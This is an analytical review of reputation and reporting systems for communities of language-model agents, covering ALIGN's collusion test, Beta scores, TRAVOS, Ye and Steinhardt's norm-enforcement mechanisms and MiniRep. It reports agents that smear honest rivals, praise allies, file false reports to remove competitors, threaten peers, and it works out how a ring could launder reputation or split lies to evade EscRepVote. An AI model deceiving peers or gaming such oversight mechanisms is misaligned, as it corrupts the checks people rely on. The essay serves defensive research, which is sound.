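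The same paper includes a simulated attack by groups that try to deceive. A leader and its copiers all gave the same false answer about a chosen target, against 25 ordinary sources, only five of which were independent. When the copiers also repeated everything the leader said about other subjects, even 1,000 of them could not get one false answer accepted. When they copied the leader only half the time on other subjects and otherwise answered at random, they looked independent, and six falsifiers were enough to get a false answer accepted. Four were enough when the leader was always right about other subjects and the copiers repeated those answers 80% of the time.

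Falsifying many answers was usually harder. The group with the accurate leader needed more than 700 members to falsify five answers, because each additional lie was another shared mistake that the method could detect. But the group that copied half the time still needed no more than 100 members to falsify 50 answers.

Dong and colleagues conclude that their models prevent falsification in most cases. That conclusion is reasonable for careless groups and most large frauds, but a ring that wants to clear one member of one accusation needs only one false answer to be accepted. If its members report honestly, or at least differently from one another, about everyone else, the method has very few shared mistakes to find.

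## Whether language-model agents do the checking

An agent that can read the public log and remember its own dealings has enough information to make all these comparisons, but a language model may not make them when it chooses an action. ALIGN's collusion test provides only indirect evidence on this question, because it measured how much the agents earned and not how they reasoned.

### Two liars among ALIGN agents

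Zhu and colleagues tested ALIGN agents against two attackers that always defected, praised each other and smeared everyone else. They measured the ALIGN agents' average payoff minus the attackers' average payoff.

The gap was positive for most of the eight models. Zhu and colleagues do not name the exceptions in their text, and their chart of the results has no printed values. Its axis runs from −6 to 8, which suggests that the attackers clearly beat at least one model. In the slides for their conference talk, Zhu and colleagues report a positive gap without mentioning exceptions.

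They attribute the result to capable agents cross-checking public reports, discounting invented criticism and giving less to attackers that keep defecting. This may be right, but the paper omits many details needed to judge it, including which of ALIGN's games the test used, how many agents took part, how many rounds they played and when the attackers could post. The attackers made up 22% of the community only if the test kept the donation game's usual nine agents and replaced two of them.

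### What a positive gap measures

The measure would be demanding in the main setup, where seven honest agents and two attackers play 36 rounds of the donation game and each pair meets once. Two honest agents meet in 21 rounds. An honest agent is the donor to an attacker in seven rounds, an attacker is the donor to an honest agent in another seven, and the two attackers meet in one.

Let $p$ be the share of the 21 honest meetings in which the donor gives, and $q$ the share of the seven meetings in which an honest donor gives to an attacker. A donation between honest agents adds 4 to their combined payoff. A donation to an attacker costs them 1 and earns the attackers 5. Averaged over the seven honest agents and the two attackers, the gap is

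$$(12p - q) - 17.5q = 12p - 18.5q$$

This ignores the discount factor, which would change the results by only a few percent.

| What honest agents do | Average honest payoff | Average attacker payoff | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Give to everyone | 11.0 | 17.5 | −6.5 |
| Always give to each other, give to attackers half the time | 11.5 | 8.8 | 2.8 |
| Give to each other half the time, give to attackers once in total | 5.9 | 2.5 | 3.4 |
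| Never give | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Always give to each other, never to attackers | 12.0 | 0 | 12.0 |

The gap is positive whenever honest agents give to attackers less than about 65% as often as they give to each other. This condition is fairly easy to meet, since honest agents could give to known liars half as often as to each other and still satisfy it.

The third row is harder to reconcile with Zhu and colleagues' explanation. There the smears work, since honest agents refuse each other half the time and lose about half their income. The gap is still positive, and larger than in the second row, because the attackers get almost nothing. A positive gap is therefore poor evidence that agents discounted false criticism. The share of donations among honest agents while the attackers were present would be better evidence, but Zhu and colleagues do not report it.

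A clearly positive gap shows that honest agents treated the attackers worse than they treated each other. If no pair met twice, a donor could not have learned about the recipient from past dealings with it, so the donor probably used the log. But using the log is much easier than cross-checking it, so the gap does not show that donors cross-checked.

### Seven honest reports against one

In the main setup, each agent donates four times and only recipients report, so the two attackers' behaviour would produce seven honest criticisms and one piece of false praise in total. The attacker that happens to be the donor when the two meet would have three criticisms and one piece of praise on its record, and the other would have four criticisms.

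ALIGN's prisoner's dilemma would need nine agents for each attacker to receive seven honest reports and one false one. This game also fits the description of the attack better, because both players report on each other and two attackers can therefore exchange praise after a single meeting. But Zhu and colleagues normally ran it with five agents and 10 rounds, so two attackers would make up 40% of the community.

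| Possible setup | Honest reports and false praise about an attacker | Honest reports and smears about an honest agent |
|---|---|---|
| Donation game, nine agents | 3 and 1, or 4 and 0 | 3 and 1 on average, 2 and 2 at worst |
| Prisoner's dilemma, five agents | 3 and 1 | 2 and 2 |
| Prisoner's dilemma, nine agents | 7 and 1 | 6 and 2 |

These counts are based on the assumptions that attackers posted only when the rules allowed it and that honest agents always cooperated with each other and reported truthfully. Under these assumptions, a simple majority count classifies every agent correctly by the end in all three setups, provided that a tie leaves an agent in good standing. An agent could therefore have passed the test by counting votes without considering who wrote them.

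Counting does worse in the early rounds, especially in the five-agent game, where the first report about an honest agent is as likely to be a smear as not. A cross-checking agent should do better in those rounds because it can discount an attacker that has already smeared it. Results broken down by round could therefore help distinguish the two strategies, but an average over the whole game hides the difference.

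In the donation game, agents could also have caught defectors without trusting any report. Each donor can see in its prompt how many units the recipient holds, and every agent knows how many units everyone started with. A donation takes 1 unit from the donor and gives the recipient 5, so an agent that has received two donations is 10 units above its starting amount if it has made none and 9 above if it has made one. Because each agent makes at most four donations, the amount by which its gain falls short of the next multiple of five is exactly the number it has made. A donor could compare this number with the agent's turns as a donor in the log and find every defection, even if the attackers' reports were false.

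Zhu and colleagues do not discuss this clue, and none of the reflections they print mentions it, so the models may well have missed it. But because the clue was available, even agents that reliably told honest agents from attackers in this game might not have weighed conflicting reports. The prisoner's dilemma does not have this problem because its prompts do not show the other player's holdings.

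### What the agents wrote about their reasons

Each agent writes a short justification with its action or message. These justifications could show whether a donor noticed two conflicting reports and how it chose between them, but Zhu and colleagues include none from the collusion test. The examples from their other experiments show agents thinking about reputation, but not about whether a report is true.

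The closest example is the DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner message about another agent's repeated defection, from a test with one constant defector. The model's only justification was the value of punishing defectors in public. It had no conflicting report to resolve, because the defector never posted anything and had no ally.

Another example shows why good behaviour is weak evidence of good reasoning. An agent running GPT-4o mini donated to a recipient called Kate and told the truth about it. It explained that Kate might return the favour when she became a donor, and might stop trusting it if she caught it lying. A careful reasoner would have acted the same way, but not for these reasons, because under the rules the two would never meet again.

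The one printed justification that considers how readers handle contradictions is Qwen3-235B-Instruct's, and there the model was planning a lie about its own defection.

The prompts encouraged some checking. Agents were to consider their memory together with the community's messages, and recipients were to judge whether the donor was trustworthy. But the prompts included no warning that a message might be false, so an agent that discounted a smear would have had to think of that possibility itself. It would be impressive if the justifications showed an agent doing this.

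A more convincing test would compare how donors treat two honest agents that behave the same way, only one of which an attacker has smeared. If donors discount the smear, both agents should receive about the same number of donations. A follow-up test could let the victim read the smear before the attacker reports on a third agent, then check whether the victim trusts that report less than other readers do.

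### A defector that stays silent

Comparing lying attackers with silent ones would show how much harm the lies themselves do. Zhu and colleagues also tested a silent attacker, a single "greedy" agent that always defected and never posted. But they used a different measure, reporting in a preprint of the paper how often each model cooperated with that agent.

| Model | Donation game: greedy agent | Donation game: regular agents | Prisoner's dilemma: greedy agent | Prisoner's dilemma: regular agents |
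|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 22% | 100% | 31% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 31% | 98% | 31% | 95% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 0% | 73% | 0% | 70% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 6% | 69% | 6% | 49% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 6% | 94% | 100% | 68% |
| GPT-4o mini | 12% | 99% | 31% | 95% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 19% | 94% | 19% | 17% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 6% | 60% | 50% | 23% |

The figures for regular agents are the same as in the runs without a greedy agent, so the table compares separate communities. Nearly all the greedy agent's figures are multiples of one-sixteenth, which suggests that each is based on only about 16 decisions, so small differences between models mean little.

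In the donation game, all eight models gave much less to the greedy agent than to regular agents. The two strongest reasoning models gave it the most, but their rates are probably consistent with checking records and trusting newcomers. A greedy agent that starts as a recipient has no record yet, so a reader that trusts newcomers will give to it once in its four turns, or 25% of the time. If it starts as a donor, it has already defected, and the same reader will give it nothing. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner's 22% falls within this 0–25% range, and o4-mini's 31% is slightly above it. Kimi-K2-Instruct gave the greedy agent nothing, but it also often refused regular agents, so it wasn't necessarily better at spotting defectors.

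Agents were worse at shunning the defector in the prisoner's dilemma than in the donation game. DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat cooperated with the defector every time, and Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite cooperated with it twice as often as with regular agents. LLaMA 4 Maverick barely distinguished between the two. Zhu and colleagues conclude that ALIGN agents can detect and ostracise greedy agents. That conclusion fits the donation game results, but in the prisoner's dilemma it fits only five of the eight models.

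The later version of the paper compares runs of 8 and 30 interactions with the greedy agent. Zhu and colleagues found that agents cooperated with it less in the longer runs, and attribute this to the spread of negative reports. But averaging over more turns could explain part of the fall. One donation to an unknown agent is 25% of the four turns it has as a recipient in the shorter runs and about 7% of the 15 in the longer ones, so the average drops even if readers learn nothing after the first defection. Thirty interactions are also too many for a community of nine in which each pair meets once. If the longer runs let agents meet the greedy agent again, they could have refused it from memory without reading any reports.

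These results help estimate the effect of the lies in the collusion test. If each model had treated two lying attackers as it treated the silent defector, and regular agents as it did in the runs without attackers, the formula above would give all eight models a positive gap of about 6 to 10 in the nine-agent donation game. Since some models fell short in the collusion test, either the lies did damage or the test used a different game. Under the same assumptions, the formula for the five-agent prisoner's dilemma becomes $8p - 17q$, and DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite and LLaMA 4 Maverick would have negative gaps even if the attackers posted nothing. Without knowing the test's setup, it is impossible to tell whether the failures were due to lies or to agents that could not identify a defector.

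### False messages without a ring

Zhu and colleagues also argue that ALIGN tolerates untruthful messages, because cooperation stayed high even though agents could write whatever they liked. In their two examples, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite thanked a defector and Qwen3-235B-Instruct condemned a generous donor. These examples are weak evidence that ALIGN can resist colluding agents.

One reason is that smears were rare. In the donation game, reasoning models used a praising tone for 99.4% of the donations they received, and chat models did so for 97.6%, so at most 0.6% and 2.4% of the reports about generous donors could have been smears. In the main setup, smears from two attackers would make up a quarter of all reports about honest agents, which is much harder to tolerate than an occasional false message.

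The two models in the examples also had the lowest cooperation rates of the eight, 60% for Gemini and 69% for Qwen. Their standard errors were 22 and 24 percentage points, so some runs must have come close to full cooperation and others close to none. An early false report could have caused a collapse, but so could an early defection that the recipient reported truthfully, and the averages are not enough to tell which happened. In one printed example, Gemini defected at the start because it saw no way for its reputation to matter.

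The models also differed in tone when describing defections, with reasoning models harshly criticizing 74.5% of them and chat models describing 77.3% neutrally. A neutral message can be accurate, but a reader that relies on tone may give it less weight than an attacker's enthusiastic praise. Zhu and colleagues do not test whether readers respond to tone or to facts.

The experiment in which donors also published accounts of their own conduct mainly shows which models lie, rather than whether readers check claims, even though each false claim stood next to the recipient's report. DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner never lied about its conduct, so its readers had no false claims to detect. Agents running Qwen3-235B-Instruct never donated, so they earned nothing whether or not readers believed them. Zhu and colleagues are right that lying went together with lower payoffs, but they compared whole communities,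 which does not show that individual liars earned less because readers caught them.

### Does a more capable model resist better?

If capable models are better at cross-checking, their communities should keep cooperating when conditions get harder. Zhu and colleagues changed the conditions in two more ways, both without attackers. In one experiment they removed the reflections that agents stored in memory, and in another they removed some advice on game theory. The normal prompts described two standard methods for finding an equilibrium, which are reasoning backwards from the last round and checking whether changing a single move would leave a player better off. The table gives cooperation in the donation game, alongside the results for self-reports.

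| Model | Normal conditions | No stored reflections | No game-theory advice | With self-reports | Truthful self-reports |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| o4-mini | 98% | 97% | 100% | 94% | 97% |
| Kimi-K2-Instruct | 73% | 0% | 46% | 22% | 49% |
| Qwen3-235B-Instruct | 69% | 0% | 69% | 0% | 36% |
| DeepSeek-V3.1 Chat | 94% | 99% | 98% | 73% | 88% |
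| GPT-4o mini | 99% | 98% | 100% | 92% | 91% |
| LLaMA 4 Maverick | 94% | 100% | 58% | 15% | 15% |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | 60% | 98% | 91% | 71% | 90% |

DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner and o4-mini cooperated at least 94% of the time, although o4-mini failed badly in one case, when its reports were digits with no agreed meaning. This supports the view that strong reasoners need less help. But GPT-4o mini was almost as steady, and it gives even when giving is a losing move. An agent may cooperate because it understands the incentives or out of habit, and an attacker can easily exploit one that gives out of habit.

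Kimi-K2-Instruct and Qwen3-235B-Instruct are harder to fit into the pattern. Zhu and colleagues class both as reasoning models when they present the main results, but call them weaker reasoners when explaining why the two models collapsed. Unless reasoning ability is measured independently of these games, the claim that capable models resist better risks being circular.

The two DeepSeek entries give the cleanest comparison because they are the same model with and without a thinking mode. In the prisoner's dilemma, the thinking version cooperated more with regular agents (100% vs. 68%) and less with the silent defector (31% vs. 100%). It also stayed honest and cooperative when donors could publish their own accounts. This is decent evidence that reasoning before acting helps an agent tell defectors from cooperators, at least in this model. It would be even more useful to know the gap between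 honest agents and lying attackers for this pair.

An agent that distrusts every report is hard to fool with false praise, but it gets little benefit from a reputation system. It also needs to act on true reports, and several models struggled with that. In ALIGN's market, sellers running Kimi-K2-Instruct made high-quality products 99% of the time. Buyers could read reviews of those products and should have ordered the customised version, but they did so only 38% of the time. With DeepSeek-V3.1 Reasoner, sellers were equally reliable and buyers ordered the customised version 95% of the time. Kimi's buyers may have been suspicious or may have ignored the reviews, but either way, good sellers lost sales.

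All eight models date from 2024 and 2025, so their failure rates may not apply to newer ones. Better reasoning could help liars as well as readers, and a test against attackers with a fixed policy cannot show whether readers would keep their advantage if the liars improved too.

### When the log gets too long

ALIGN's agents read the entire public log before each decision, which is possible with 36 messages but not with millions. Zhu and colleagues propose storing the log elsewhere and retrieving only the messages relevant to an agent's current partner. They also recommend that real systems include ways to verify agents' reports, because a reputation system without safeguards could be used to exclude agents unfairly.

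Retrieval would solve the problem of length, but it could remove the evidence needed for cross-checking. Suppose A praises X and has also smeared several agents the reader knows to be honest. A reader with the whole log can connect these reports and doubt the praise, but one that retrieves only the reports about X sees A's praise and no reason to discount it. The system would also have to retrieve what each reviewer has written about other agents, or keep a running measure of each reviewer's reliability.

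## Discounting reporters by their record

An agent that keeps a running measure of each reporter's reliability can discount a report without rereading everything that reporter has written. The measure is easy to calculate once the agent knows which past reports were right, but finding that out is much harder. The main methods differ mostly in how they do it.

### The Beta score

Suppose a reporter has been right seven times and wrong once. Its success rate is 0.875, but a newcomer with a single correct report would have a perfect rate of 1. Jøsang and Ismail (2002), in *The Beta Reputation System*, avoid this problem by starting both counts at one. An agent with $r$ good outcomes and $s$ bad ones then scores

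$$\frac{r+1}{r+s+2}$$

An unknown agent scores 0.5, one good outcome raises this to 0.67, and seven good outcomes with one bad one give 0.8.

The formula follows from Bayes' rule. Before seeing any outcomes, the reader treats every rate of good behaviour between 0 and 1 as equally likely. Each outcome makes some rates more likely and others less, which produces a curve called a Beta distribution. The score is the mean of this distribution. The curve gets narrower as outcomes accumulate, so its width shows how much evidence supports the score.

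Jøsang and Ismail designed the score for online markets, where $r$ and $s$ count good and bad feedback about a trader. They combine feedback from several people by adding up the counts, and they let old feedback fade by multiplying it by a number below 1 whenever new feedback arrives. They also give less weight to feedback from people with poor reputations. Suppose the reader has had $r_Y$ good and $s_Y$ bad experiences with agent Y, which now reports $r$ good and $s$ bad outcomes with a stranger. The reader counts the good outcomes as only

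$$\frac{2\,r_Y\,r}{(s_Y+2)(r+s+2)+2\,r_Y}$$

and shrinks the bad ones in the same proportion. If Y's own record is seven good and one bad, its report of ten good outcomes counts as 2.8. If Y's record is one good and seven bad, the same report counts as 0.18, and if the reader has no experience with Y, it counts as nothing.

This protects the reader against liars that also trade dishonestly. But the formula uses Y's general reputation, so a ring member that trades honestly but lies in its reports would keep its full weight. Jøsang and Ismail also assume that reports are independent, but a ring's reports are not independent.

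In one real case, three men tried to sell a fake painting on eBay for $135,805. Two of them had good ratings, partly from honest sales and partly from rating each other favourably. The buyer became suspicious just before paying, but nothing in the ratings had indicated fraud.

### Dropping ratings far from the majority

Whitby, Jøsang and Indulska (2004) extended the Beta system with a filter against unfair ratings. For each reporter, the filter draws the Beta curve implied by that reporter's ratings of X alone. If X's overall score falls in the extreme tail of the curve, the reporter's ratings differ too much from everyone else's, so the filter drops them. It then recalculates the overall score and repeats the process until all the remaining reporters pass.

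Suppose X behaves well only 10% of the time. Ten reporters have each dealt with X ten times. The honest ones each report one good outcome and nine bad ones, while the ring members each report ten good ones. With a cut-off at the most extreme 1% of each tail, the filter changes X's score as follows.

| Reporters | X's score before filtering | X's score after filtering |
|---|---|---|
| Seven honest, three in the ring | 0.37 | 0.11 |
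| Three honest, seven in the ring | 0.73 | 0.99 |

The filter works very well while honest reporters are in the majority. But even a small ring can outnumber them among one agent's reporters. The filter then drops the honest reporters and gives X a nearly perfect score, which is worse than not filtering at all.

The filter also needs several ratings from each reporter. When each pair meets only once, as in ALIGN, a single piece of praise produces a very wide curve, so the filter would keep that praise until 18 criticisms contradicted it.

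### Comparing witnesses with later outcomes

The alternative is to judge witnesses by what happens afterwards. *TRAVOS* (Teacy, Patel and colleagues, 2006) presents a trust model for software agents that belong to different organisations. An agent first calculates a Beta score from its own dealings with X. It then calculates its confidence, the probability that X's true rate of good behaviour lies within a chosen margin of the score. With a margin of 0.2, confidence is 40% before any dealings and 97% after ten good ones. The agent asks others about X only when its confidence is too low, so an agent with plenty of experience of X never exposes itself to liars.

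When the agent does ask witnesses, it judges each one by how accurate that witness's past opinions proved in the agent's own dealings. Teacy and colleagues point out that many other methods assume inaccurate raters are a minority, but theirs does not need to. If seven ring members praise X and X then cheats the agent, the agent has evidence against all seven, however few honest witnesses there were.

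The agent gets this evidence by being cheated, though, and a ring can make it hard to collect. A ring member that has given 20 accurate opinions about outsiders has a Beta score of 0.95 when it first vouches for its partner. If the partner needs to cheat each victim only once, it has already done so by the time the member's score drops.

A ring can also turn the method against honest witnesses. Teacy and colleagues note that combining opinions works properly only if X treats everyone alike. Suppose X deliberately treats one agent well and cheats the others. The others' warnings are true, but they don't match that agent's experience, so it starts to discount those witnesses.

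### Liars that nobody told to lie

In *Norm Enforcement for AI Agents*, Ye and Steinhardt (2026) tested the use of reporters' records with language-model agents. The agents reported rule-breaking to a platform, which could ban the accused agent and end its earnings. Unlike ALIGN's public messages, these reports went only to the platform. The other agents saw who had been banned but not who had reported whom, so only the platform could discount the reports.

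They simulated three environments for 15 rounds each.

| Environment | Agents | What each agent does | What it earns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Social media | 16 to 64 | Advertises a product in a public post | Votes from 64 simulated users |
| Chatbots | 16 to 64 | Answers the same request as one opponent | 1 if most of five simulated users prefer its answer |
| Fishery | 4 to 20 | Takes up to 100 fish from a shared lake | The fish it catches |

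Each environment had rules adapted from real ones, such as Meta's advertising standards, OpenAI's usage policies and a United Nations code for responsible fishing. Half of the agents in every run were bad, and Ye and Steinhardt ran each setting with eight random seeds.

Ye and Steinhardt made bad agents in two ways. Some were copies of a Qwen3 model fine-tuned (trained further) on insecure code and bad advice, including medical advice. This data had nothing to do with advertising, fishing or reporting, and the agents' instructions were to follow the rules. The good agents in these runs were copies fine-tuned on secure code and good advice. In other runs, the researchers made agents bad with prompts. One prompt told them to win at all costs, a second hinted that they could use the platform's rules to eliminate competitors, and a third told them outright to file reports for this purpose.

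In the social media and chatbot environments, the fine-tuned bad agents filed a much higher share of false reports than the good agents. Some openly said they had reported a rival because its product competed with theirs or because its post might draw customers away. Ye and Steinhardt found the same pattern with a second model, GPT-OSS-120B. In the social media environment, bad agents also filed more false reports after training on 20,000 bad examples than after 10,000.

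Ye and Steinhardt's results are better evidence than ALIGN's that agents may start smearing others on their own, because ALIGN's attackers were instructed to lie. The exact rates of false reporting are less certain. A report counted as false if a language-model judge had not flagged the accused agent, and that judge missed 20–24% of the rule-breakers that a stronger judge found. Ye and Steinhardt point out that these missed cases make their estimates of rule-breaking conservative. They probably also make the estimates of false reporting too high. The missed cases are unlikely to explain the gap between good and bad agents, since the same judge assessed both.

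### Why the fishery was different

In the fishery, the same fine-tuned bad agents filed mostly accurate reports. Ye and Steinhardt explain this by the agents' interests. An agent competing for votes gains equally from the removal of any rival, whether or not that rival broke a rule. With 16 agents and 64 votes, the average agent gets up to 4 votes a round, and removing one rival raises this to almost 4.3.

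The lake in the fishery can regrow at most 225 fish a round, or about 11 for each of 20 agents. An agent that takes the maximum of 100 uses up nearly half of that. Removing it saves about nine times as many fish as removing an agent that takes its fair share, so even a selfish agent does best to report the real offenders.

This is a plausible explanation, but the environments differ in other ways too. In the fishery, every agent sees what all the others caught, so accurate reports are easy to write. A chatbot sees only its last opponent's answer. The incentive is also weaker among the chatbots than Ye and Steinhardt suggest, because each agent plays one match a round and removing a weak rival would only make its future opponents harder. (The chatbot prompt also reminded every agent to consider reporting its last opponent, because agents had rarely done so in early trials.)

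A higher rate of rule-breaking could make reports more accurate by chance, but this cannot easily explain why reports were more accurate in the fishery than among the chatbots. In the transcripts that Ye and Steinhardt used to check their judge, the judge flagged 55% of agents in the fishery and 56% among the chatbots, compared with 31% on social media.

Agents prompted to win at all costs filed many false reports in the fishery, far more than the fine-tuned agents did. When any report led to removal, they eliminated most of the agents within three rounds. A shared interest in removing real offenders therefore restrains only agents that consider the effects of their reports.

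### Five ways to act on a report

Ye and Steinhardt compared five mechanisms. Four use a verifier, a small language model that reads the accused agent's last three rounds of actions and the reporter's stated reason, then decides whether the accused agent broke a rule.

| Mechanism | When the verifier checks | Whom the platform removes | What a rejected report costs its author |
|---|---|---|---|
| Naive | Never | Every accused agent | Nothing |
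| Checked | After every report | Agents found guilty | Nothing |
| Backfire | After every report | Agents found guilty and authors of rejected reports | Removal |
| RepVote | When reports from reliable authors add up to enough suspicion | Agents found guilty | Some reliability |
| EscRepVote | As in RepVote | Agents found guilty | More reliability each time |

RepVote uses a Beta score for each reporter, with a more generous start. If the verifier has confirmed $v$ of an agent's reports and rejected $f$, its reliability is

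$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+f}$$

A new agent therefore starts with a reliability of 2/3. When it reports another agent, the platform adds its reliability to a running total of suspicion against the accused. The verifier runs a check once that total reaches 2/3, so a single report from a new agent is enough. The platform then updates the reliability of everyone who contributed and resets the total. One rejected report lowers a new agent's reliability to 1/2. After that, it needs support from another agent, or a second report of its own, to trigger a check.

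EscRepVote makes each false report cost more than the last. The first counts as 3 failures, the second as 6, the third as 9, and so on, which gives

$$\frac{2+v}{3+v+3\cdot\frac{f(f+1)}{2}}$$

To compare the mechanisms, Ye and Steinhardt tracked the share of rule-breakers and the share of compliant agents that each mechanism had removed by each round. They converted these shares into a score where 1 means the mechanism did no better than removing agents at random, and higher is better.

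| Environment and type of bad agent | Naive | Checked | Backfire | RepVote | EscRepVote |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Social media, fine-tuned | 1.33 | 1.89 | 1.95 | 2.30 | 2.76 |
| Social media, told to win | 1.97 | 3.38 | 1.73 | 3.26 | 3.25 |
| Social media, hint to abuse reports | 1.14 | 1.89 | 2.13 | 2.22 | 2.43 |
| Social media, told to abuse reports | 0.91 | 1.34 | 3.00 | 1.63 | 1.94 |
| Chatbots, fine-tuned | 1.10 | 1.89 | 0.72 | 1.41 | 2.39 |
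| Chatbots, told to win | 2.18 | 5.07 | 3.87 | 3.35 | 3.93 |
| Chatbots, hint to abuse reports | 1.05 | 2.15 | 5.80 | 3.16 | 4.16 |
| Chatbots, told to abuse reports | 0.74 | 1.36 | 6.83 | 1.62 | 1.83 |
| Fishery, fine-tuned | 3.14 | 3.76 | 4.23 | 7.65 | 4.47 |
| Fishery, told to win | 0.81 | 1.24 | 1.62 | 1.25 | 1.91 |
| Fishery, hint to abuse reports | 0.97 | 1.15 | 2.00 | 1.52 | 1.77 |
| Fishery, told to abuse reports | 0.92 | 0.92 | 2.45 | 1.56 | 2.23 |

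Checking reports helped in 11 of the 12 settings and made no visible difference in the other. Backfire came first in five settings, more than any other mechanism, and all five involved agents whose prompt encouraged them to abuse reports. Such agents file so many false reports that they are soon removed. But Backfire also removes honest agents that make a mistake or whose accurate report the verifier wrongly rejects. Among the chatbots with fine-tuned bad agents, it scored only 0.72, the worst result in the table and worse than removing agents at random.

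EscRepVote came first in only four settings but second in another seven, and its lowest score was 1.77. Ye and Steinhardt conclude that it is the best choice for a platform that does not know what kind of liars it will face. That is reasonable, although the exact rankings are uncertain. Among the chatbots told to win, EscRepVote scored 3.93 in the main test but 3.13 in a smaller test with four seeds, and some of the gaps between mechanisms are much smaller than that 0.80 difference.

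Keeping records also reduced the verifier's work in most settings, because the platform could ignore reports from known liars. EscRepVote used less of the verifier's time than Checked in eight of the 12.

### Laundering a reputation

Reputation laundering means mixing true reports with false ones so that the reporter stays credible. Suppose an agent has filed ten reports that the verifier confirmed and ten that it rejected. RepVote treats true and false reports symmetrically, so the agent's reliability is

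$$\frac{2+10}{3+10+10} = 0.52$$

Now suppose that each false report counts three times as much as a true one, an asymmetric rule that Ye and Steinhardt analyse as a step between their two mechanisms. The reliability falls to

$$\frac{2+10}{3+10+3\times 10} = 0.28$$

Under EscRepVote, the ten false reports cost $3 \times (1 + 2 + \dots + 10) = 165$, and the reliability is

$$\frac{2+10}{3+10+165} = 0.07$$

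The difference grows with time. If an agent keeps lying in half of its reports, its reliability settles at 0.5 under the symmetric rule and 0.25 under the asymmetric one, but falls towards 0 under EscRepVote.

A launderer cares most about staying at 2/3 or above, where a single report from it is enough to trigger a check. After ten false reports, staying there takes 20 confirmed reports under the symmetric rule, 60 under the asymmetric rule and 330 under EscRepVote.

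Ye and Steinhardt prove that under EscRepVote, no agent that lies in a fixed share of its reports can stay above the threshold forever. But the proof applies equally to honest mistakes. An honest agent with 90 confirmed reports and 10 rejected ones would have a reliability of 0.89 under RepVote but only 0.36 under EscRepVote, and at the same error rate its reliability would eventually fall towards 0. This hardly matters in a simulation of 15 rounds, but a permanent platform would eventually ignore its most active honest reporters. Giving old reports less weight, as Jøsang and Ismail do, would help these reporters, but it would also help a patient launderer.

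### What a ring could do differently

The bad agents in Ye and Steinhardt's study mostly lied for their own benefit and rarely tried to coordinate. On social media, some asked others to report a third agent. In the fishery, a few proposed secret overfishing or threatened to report competitors. Those threats are a small practical precedent for the blackmail that is theoretically possible in the donation game. Ye and Steinhardt say their analysis does not cover coordinated attacks.

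A ring could get around EscRepVote by dividing its false reports among its members, because the penalty increases only when the same reporter lies repeatedly. One agent needs 330 confirmed reports to make up for ten false ones. If ten members file one false report each, each needs only six confirmed reports to get back to 2/3. The ring then needs 60 in total, the same as under the asymmetric rule, so escalation adds no protection.

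Taking turns also gives the verifier more chances to make a mistake that helps the ring. Suppose the verifier wrongly confirms one smear in ten, and that its errors are independent. Under EscRepVote, a new agent that reports the same innocent target every round triggers two checks in the first five rounds, which gives it a 19% chance of getting the target removed. Five ring members that take turns trigger five checks, which raises the chance to 41%. A lone liar would have the same 41% chance under Checked, where the platform keeps no records.

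The verifier matters so much because a reporter's reliability determines only whether the verifier checks a report, not what it concludes. The verifier's findings are also the evidence behind every reliability score. A verifier can read a public post, but in ALIGN nobody outside a donation sees what the donor did. Without a verifier, a platform would have to use other reports to infer which ones were true, and a large enough ring can corrupt those reports.

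The study also did not test false praise, because its agents could only accuse one another. A platform could keep the same kind of record for praise, but it would have to check agents that nobody had complained about. It could also use payments or fines as well as lowering a reporter's reliability, which might deter liars who care little about their records.

### Weighting agents in a debate

Records are harder to rely on when liars earn good ones by behaving honestly and then attack together. *MiniRep* (Zhang, Liu and colleagues, 2026) studied this problem in multi-agent debate, where several agents answer the same question and a program combines their answers. The agents do not report on one another, but the program must decide how much weight to give each one.

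Weighting agents by past performance alone can mislead the program. In one example, ten agents look for the centre of a circle. Seven honest agents give the right answer, (3, −1), and three malicious agents with excellent records all give (3, 1). If the three have more accumulated weight than the seven, the program chooses the wrong answer.

MiniRep therefore starts with each agent's record and adjusts it for the quality of its current answer. It estimates quality from how well the answer agrees with the others and from a small language model's judgement of whether the answer is correct. Another small model checks for signs of manipulation. MiniRep does not count agents that run the same underlying model as independent sources, and it limits their total influence. It then combines the answers of seven of the ten agents and updates their records for the next question.

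Zhang and colleagues made three of the ten agents malicious and tried seven attacks. In three, the malicious agents agreed on a false answer, in one case supporting it with different explanations. In two others, they behaved honestly until they had good records. In the last two, they made one small change to an honest answer, such as swapping an arithmetic operation. Zhang and colleagues also varied which agents were malicious and how capable the ten agents were, which gave 112 attack conditions for each of three sets of 100 tasks. The table compares MiniRep's average scores with those of the best of seven other methods.

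| Task | No attack: best other method | No attack: MiniRep | Under attack: best other method | Under attack: MiniRep |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Competition maths | 59.25% | 66.75% | 54.37% | 61.95% |
| Naming emotions, exact match | 21.50% | 21.75% | 19.59% | 21.16% |
| Naming emotions, partial credit | 36.42% | 34.42% | 34.87% | 33.94% |
| Writing code | 79.50% | 77.75% | 77.92% | 78.15% |

MiniRep had the highest score in 84 of the 112 attack conditions in maths, including all 28 with seven strong models and three weak ones. But it led by 7.5 points without an attack and 7.6 with one, so nearly all of this advantage comes from choosing better answers in general rather than from resisting liars. On the other tasks, its score relative to the best alternative improved by one to two points under attack, which is modest evidence of resistance.

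The results for agents that first built up good records are similarly modest. Zhang and colleagues highlight eight such conditions in the coding task. MiniRep beat the best alternative in five, tied in two and lost in one. Its wins were by one to three points, or one to three of the 100 tasks. They do not test whether the differences are statistically significant.

Zhang and colleagues argue that older reputation systems do not transfer to debate, because users see only the combined answer and cannot rate each agent's contribution. Still, the Beta score was the strongest alternative under attack in maths and on both measures of naming emotions. Zhang and colleagues had to supply it with estimates of each answer's quality, so getting evidence for the record was again the harder part of the problem.

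Two features of the test made it harder for malicious agents to succeed. The main experiments skipped the debate, so these agents could not persuade honest ones to change their answers. MiniRep also had information about which agents shared an underlying model, so it could limit their combined influence. A ring whose members run different models would escape that limit.

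## Making false reports unprofitable

Besides discounting false reports to remove their effect, a community can remove the motive for lying by making reporters expect to do worse if they lie. This deterrence can work even on a new agent with no record to lose, provided the agent has money at stake.

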